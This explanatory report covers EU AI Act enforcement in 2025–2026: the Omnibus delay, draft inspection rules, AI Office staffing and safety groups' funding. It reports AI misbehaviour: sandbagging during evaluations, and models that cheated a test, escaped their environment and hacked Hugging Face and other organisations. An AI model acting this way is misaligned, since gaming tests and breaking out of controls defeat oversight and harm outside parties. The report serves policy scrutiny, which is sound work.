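The GPAI duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime it proposed the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI part of the proposal on 7 May 2026. The amendment postpones the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as industrial machinery. It also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

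The Commission defended the delay by saying that the technical standards were late. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* replies that Article 41 of the Act already lets the Commission issue temporary "common specifications" when standards are missing. CeSIA thought the delay would weaken protection and encourage companies to ask for further exemptions.

Rights groups wanted lawmakers to reject the whole amendment. In *AI Omnibus deal lawmakers should reject a rollback of AI safeguards*, Amnesty International, EDRi, Access Now and others argued that it rewarded industry lobbying and made it normal to reopen hard-won protections. Lawmakers still adopted it. CeSIA and the rights groups were on the same side, although the delay mostly affected recruitment, policing and other uses on which rights groups campaign, while the duties for GPAI models kept their original dates.

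### Rules for inspecting a model

The Act lets the Commission evaluate a GPAI model itself, but says little about how. In March 2026 the Commission published a draft regulation on the procedure. FLI's comments, sent the next month as *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), support much of the draft, above all the access it would give inspectors. Inspectors could examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the computers it runs on, and would have every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They could also order the developer to switch off any logging that would let the company follow the inspection.

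Access of this kind matters because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Uuk cited the evaluator METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. An inspector who can only send questions and read answers may miss this. Uuk also wanted inspectors to have access to the model with and without its safeguards, since safeguards can hide a dangerous ability that reappears when someone bypasses them.

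FLI's most detailed request was about the outside experts the Commission may appoint. The draft covered their contracts and shared ownership with AI companies over the previous 12 months. FLI wanted it to cover research funding, advisory posts and free computing power as well, and to bar experts from taking a job with a developer for a year after their appointment.

FLI was more lenient about experts' past ties. Until August 2028, they could come straight from an AI company if they cut their current ties. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude them. FLI reasoned that few people can evaluate these models, and many of them work for the companies that make them. The concession is sensible, but it means an expert could help inspect a former employer's model during the first two years of enforcement.

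FLI also asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential. A small firm that builds its product on a large developer's model might otherwise lose access to the model for reporting a fault in it. FLI's other requests were for longer evaluations, recurring penalties for companies that stay in breach, and a clear power to act against models already on sale.

The Commission would also have to publish summaries of its findings and let civil-society organisations submit evidence during proceedings. FLI would benefit from that itself, though EU competition law already lets interested third parties comment.

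In November the Future of Life Institute commented on a separate draft, which covers the AI Office's enforcement against AI systems, not models. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asks for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment on time limits. It otherwise broadly supports the draft's rules on access to files and limitation periods.

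### About forty people

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They allow it to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, take a model off the EU market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

Other counts are similar. McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 people. These counts probably cover roughly the same team, so they should not be added together.

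Eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to increase its AI Act staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech business site that does not name the organisations. There is a case for more staff regardless of the letter, because inspecting a model's weights takes rare technical skills and the same few dozen people have to follow developers in the United States, China and Europe.

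The MEP Axel Voss was also dissatisfied. He said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents soon tested the new powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, in an attempt to cheat on an evaluation, had broken out of the test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during testing.

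The Commission first used its powers in the last week of August. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. A company that ignores such a request gets a second one and can then be fined for not answering.

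By October the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

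Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the main legal question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and some lawyers think this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

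The exemption leaves a gap in the part of the law that safety groups care about most, because a model that its developer cannot control is dangerous before anyone sells it. CFG had asked for outside evaluation before development, which would have covered some of the period before sale.

In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the heads of the EU's governments. Two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, signed it, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

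The signatories also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what developers tell it. Much of the system depends on developers reporting accurately. For example, a developer works out for itself whether its training run has passed the computing threshold that brings stricter duties. The letter's other requests went beyond the Act. The signatories wanted the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed. Like FLI in 2022, they argued that strict rules would benefit European companies.

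The Commission took its first steps before the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted them. In November the Commission also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected anyone in the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Other questions concerned reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). By 6 December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company.

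## Press scrutiny of funding and effective-altruist ties, 2022 to 2026

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which published the November 2026 letter asking for full enforcement, have all received money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. So have FLI, which he co-founded, and SaferAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn and a few other donors choose charities, publicly lists these grants by year and amount. Since 2022, journalists and other campaigners have asked what effect such funding has in Brussels.

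### Who pays

Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015 for an AI safety research programme, according to the EA Forum, the effective-altruism movement's main discussion site. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch, a database run by a conservative American think tank. FLI may have raised less than that when it sold the coins.

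The Future of Life Institute has been funded mostly by Buterin's gift since then. An earlier version of its *Finances* page reports spending of $17 million in 2024 and only $85,000 of income from individual and new donors. The current version reports spending of $46.2 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other charities.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) received its first money from the Tanka Foundation and from the Dreamery Foundation, through which CFG's co-founder Steven Schuurman gives. According to CFG's *Funding principles* page, which lists no amounts, this money covers basic costs for five years and the Powoki Foundation also gives general support. CFG reports that it had an income of €5.58 million in 2025 and drew on reserves for the rest of its spending. Its *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) states that the board, which Schuurman chairs, would "ultimately like"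 no single donor to supply most of CFG's annual income, but expects this to take time. The wording suggests that one donor still supplied a majority when the board approved the plan.

| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Elon Musk | $10 million | 2015 |
| FLI | Tallinn, directly or through the fund | $630,000 | 2019–2020 |
| FLI | Vitalik Buterin | Cryptocurrency valued at $665.8 million | 2021 |
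| CFG | Dreamery, Tanka and Powoki foundations | Not listed | – |
| CFG | ACX Grants | $30,000 | 2025 |
| The Future Society | Tallinn, directly or through the fund | $737,000 | 2020–2026 |
| The Future Society | FLI | $365,000 | 2023 |
| The Future Society | Dustin Moskovitz | $277,000 | 2026 |
| SaferAI | Tallinn | $509,000 | 2022–2025 |

The table leaves out $40,000 that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave to FLI and The Future Society in 2020. It also leaves out matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the group raises money elsewhere. These came to $111,000 for SaferAI in 2025 and $150,000 for The Future Society in 2026.

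The grant list does not show a group's whole income. The Future Society's register entry gives FLI's 2023 grant as €365,000, presumably the same grant in the wrong currency. That grant and Tallinn's $11,000 that year together made up less than a fifth of the group's budget. The list also does not show Tallinn's share of SaferAI's income, but his first grant came from a 2022 funding round, before SaferAI was founded in Paris, so he was one of its earliest backers.

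Effective altruism has no membership list, so the best guide to a donor's ties to it is what else the donor funds. Tallinn clearly supports the movement, as his money also went to the Centre for Effective Altruism ($117,000 in 2025) and the EA Infrastructure Fund ($699,000 in 2021). Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, clearly supports it too. He is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of the movement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who runs ACX Grants, has many effective altruists among his readers.

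Musk and Buterin gave to a group that works on existential risk, which does not by itself make them effective altruists. Schuurman seems to have other priorities, as the Dreamery Foundation has supported pro-climate and pro-European political parties and youth-led campaigns. CFG does not describe the outlook of the Tanka and Powoki foundations, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no grant to CFG.

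### Politico's profile of FLI

Politico published a profile of FLI on 29 November 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. As retold by the Armenian site News.am, the profile described FLI as a lobby group with Musk as its most prominent patron and ties to effective altruism, which it described as a controversial ideology popular with technology billionaires. It suggested that Musk's recent purchase of Twitter and his ongoing layoffs of much of its staff might make lawmakers nervous about talking to FLI.

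Musk was FLI's best-known donor, but on paper Buterin's gift was more than sixty times as large. Musk's money went to academic research, six years before FLI opened its Brussels office.

The profile also reported concern that FLI's interest in unlikely threats could distract from more pressing problems. Mark Brakel, who then ran FLI's European policy, responded with examples of harm that had already happened. He cited plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on an algorithm trained to hold people's attention. Brakel called these "AI safety failures today" and expected worse from more powerful systems.

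Kai Zenner, the adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, praised FLI's staff as "rather pragmatic" and said they had "legal and technical expertise", but found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". Zenner knew the subject well but was not neutral, since Voss had already proposed a version of what FLI wanted on general-purpose AI.

According to the profile, Google and Microsoft had lost the argument to FLI. This was premature, because a week later the Council adopted a text that postponed most duties for general-purpose AI and gave developers a way to avoid them.

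### Officials and advisers

By 2026 press scrutiny had moved from the lobbyists to the regulator. On 25 March, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's concern with catastrophe has growing influence and could affect how the EU regulates AI companies. He contrasted this concern with a tradition of AI ethics based on human rights. MLex, the regulatory news service that published the article, labelled it as comment. The article's public opening does not name or count the officials, or define "links".

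The definition of a link matters a great deal in a unit of about 40 people. A link could be a current grant, a former job at a charity that Tallinn funds, or attendance at a student conference ten years ago. A current grant would give an official a reason to please the donor, while attending the conference would show little beyond an early interest in the subject.

Tallinn's money has supported METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. If the Commission wants people with that experience, it will find it hard to avoid those who have worked for organisations that effective altruists fund.

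Officials can be biased without having a conflict of interest. A small unit has to choose which risks to examine first, and people who worry most about loss of control will probably start with that. However, the AI Office's first requests, in August 2026, do not suggest that it ignores other risks, since it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

The evidence about the Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office, is firmer. Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of twelve people who assessed grant applications for Tallinn, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Each assessor estimated the benefit of giving each organisation more money. Tallinn decided how much to trust each assessor and could adjust the final amounts.

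Ó hÉigeartaigh helped a major donor to the safety groups decide where to give. But the six assessors in his part of the round recommended nothing for The Future Society or SaferAI, and almost all the money for both came through a separate group of three assessors. His role is a reason for disclosure, but the results do not suggest that he favoured either organisation.

Any past job Moës held at The Future Society would matter because that group lobbies the office the panel advises. Uuk's newsletter does not give Moës's employment history. If he did work there, he should disclose it and perhaps stay out of cases in which the group has submitted evidence, though the job would not show that he still takes its side.

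People also move from official posts into advocacy. Brakel was a diplomat before he joined FLI, and Uuk did research for the Commission. Donors fund training too. In 2024, Tallinn gave $123,000 to the Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy. That money may change who applies for jobs at the AI Office, but the Commission still decides whom to hire.

### Discrimination and rights

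In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, published in September 2025, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) developed the worry about distraction in Politico's profile into a full argument. They wrote for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people. They accept that long-term risks deserve attention and that highly capable models need rules now, but they criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today.

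Longtermists often multiply the probability of an outcome by the number of people it would affect. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction then saves a million lives on average. By this arithmetic, it far outranks a policy certain to protect 100,000 people from discrimination.

Loi and colleagues object that nobody can measure the one-in-a-million figure. A person can toss a coin many times and count the heads, but the probability of extinction from AI is a personal judgement. They also argue that rights are not quantities that a large enough benefit can outweigh, and that violating rights might itself lead to catastrophe by weakening democracies until governments can no longer cooperate against a serious threat. They admit that showing longtermists neglect such risks would take more research.

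These are good objections to choosing policies by expected value, but they are weaker against the safety groups' work on the AI Act, because FLI's case for regulating general-purpose AI did not depend on the far future. Its early papers were about biased language models and unfair costs for European firms, and the AI Now Institute also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI.

AlgorithmWatch's complaint applies better to the Code of Practice, because the Code's mandatory list of risks still included those that worry safety groups most but no longer included discrimination. However, the known requests for that change came from Google and Microsoft.

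The grant records also partly support the critics. Three assessors in Tallinn's 2025 round had a special brief to consider fairness. They recommended $1.8 million of the $34.3 million total, less than the fund had expected, while the main group of assessors recommended more than expected. This is a rough measure, because assessors often looked at applications outside their brief. Tallinn does fund some rights work, including $142,000 in 2026 for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law.

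The paper's reference to "imagined catastrophes" has held up less well. Within a year, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office can now investigate loss of control. The incidents do not confirm anyone's estimate of extinction risk, though, and screening tools can still reject job applicants unfairly.

### A few rich donors

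Loi and colleagues also argue that effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources", and they name FLI and Open Philanthropy as influential organisations. Their most specific example is an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed an adviser with US Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. They compare this to a foundation placing an adviser with an MEP, but give no European example.

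The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that Buterin's gift was unconditional and that he has no role in its decisions. It argues that the endowment protects its independence, which is plausible because a donor cannot threaten to withhold money already given. But the endowment also means that FLI does not need to keep anyone else's support. Unlike a trade union, which loses fees when it loses its members' confidence, FLI can carry on for as long as its reserves last.

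Tallinn's position is different because he is one of FLI's five directors. FLI previously said on its finances page that donors other than Tallinn did not influence its positions, and the current version adds that he is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. Schuurman has a similar double role at CFG. Both arrangements are public, and founders often sit on the boards of organisations they fund, but in each case a donor has a formal say in what the group does.

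Groups that share a donor also look more independent of one another than they are. An MEP who sees three organisations on a letter may assume they hold three separate opinions, without knowing that Tallinn has funded all of them.

None of this shows that a donor dictated a position on the AI Act. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its grants to these groups as "general support", with no policy attached. Donors can choose groups that already agree with them, so they have little need to give instructions. Their money mainly affects which groups exist and how many people they can employ, which is still a form of influence.

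CFG received $30,000 from ACX Grants for its scenarios about the future of AI. Nearly all the money went towards one analyst's salary, covering most of it for four months. CFG's accounts on Manifund, a charitable funding site, also include a €21 lunch with policymakers. The team tested more than forty policy options against five scenarios, published the twenty that did best, and presented the scenarios to officials from the Commission and national governments. ACX Grants, which has no office in Brussels, therefore helped pay for briefings there, although CFG does not identify any decision that changed as a result in its report.

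Lobbying money does not explain the Act itself well. FLI's declared EU lobbying spending in 2024 was about 3% of its total spending, and Meta declares far more than FLI. If spending had decided the outcome, the rules on general-purpose AI would be much closer to what Meta wanted.

### Ties to AI companies

Other critics think the movement is too friendly to the industry. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that its ties to AI companies are now too strong and that it is too willing to let AI take over from humans. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believe in AI's benefits and fear its dangers. Fortune (2020) describes Musk and Tallinn, both FLI donors, as early backers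 of OpenAI.

In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and other Trump administration officials called the movement's ideology dangerous. A year earlier, by contrast, Loi and colleagues had written that effective altruism and longtermism fitted well with Silicon Valley's ambitions and the administration's politics. The movement includes people who build advanced AI and people who want to restrict it, so a group's association with it is a poor guide to what that group will ask of a regulator.

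FLI says it takes no money from Big Tech or from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. CFG has a looser rule and refuses only "primary funding" from corporations. Neither rule mentions individuals who made their fortunes in the industry. Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, gave The Future Society its grant the year after Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. The Future Society had wanted a stricter Code than the one Meta rejected, so there is no sign that it serves Meta's interests.

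The groups' demands are their best defence, because a group working for OpenAI or Anthropic would be unlikely to make them. FLI and The Future Society supported binding duties that large developers resisted, and the November 2026 letter asked the Commission to enforce them in full.

Loi and colleagues make a subtler version of the charge that is harder to dismiss. They argue that companies can talk about distant risks without threatening their profits. During the drafting of the Code, companies fought harder over copyright than over outside testing, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. FLI was also willing to let experts come straight from AI companies to help with the early inspections. But safety rules could now cost companies money, because the possible investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic concern safety and could lead to a heavy fine for each.
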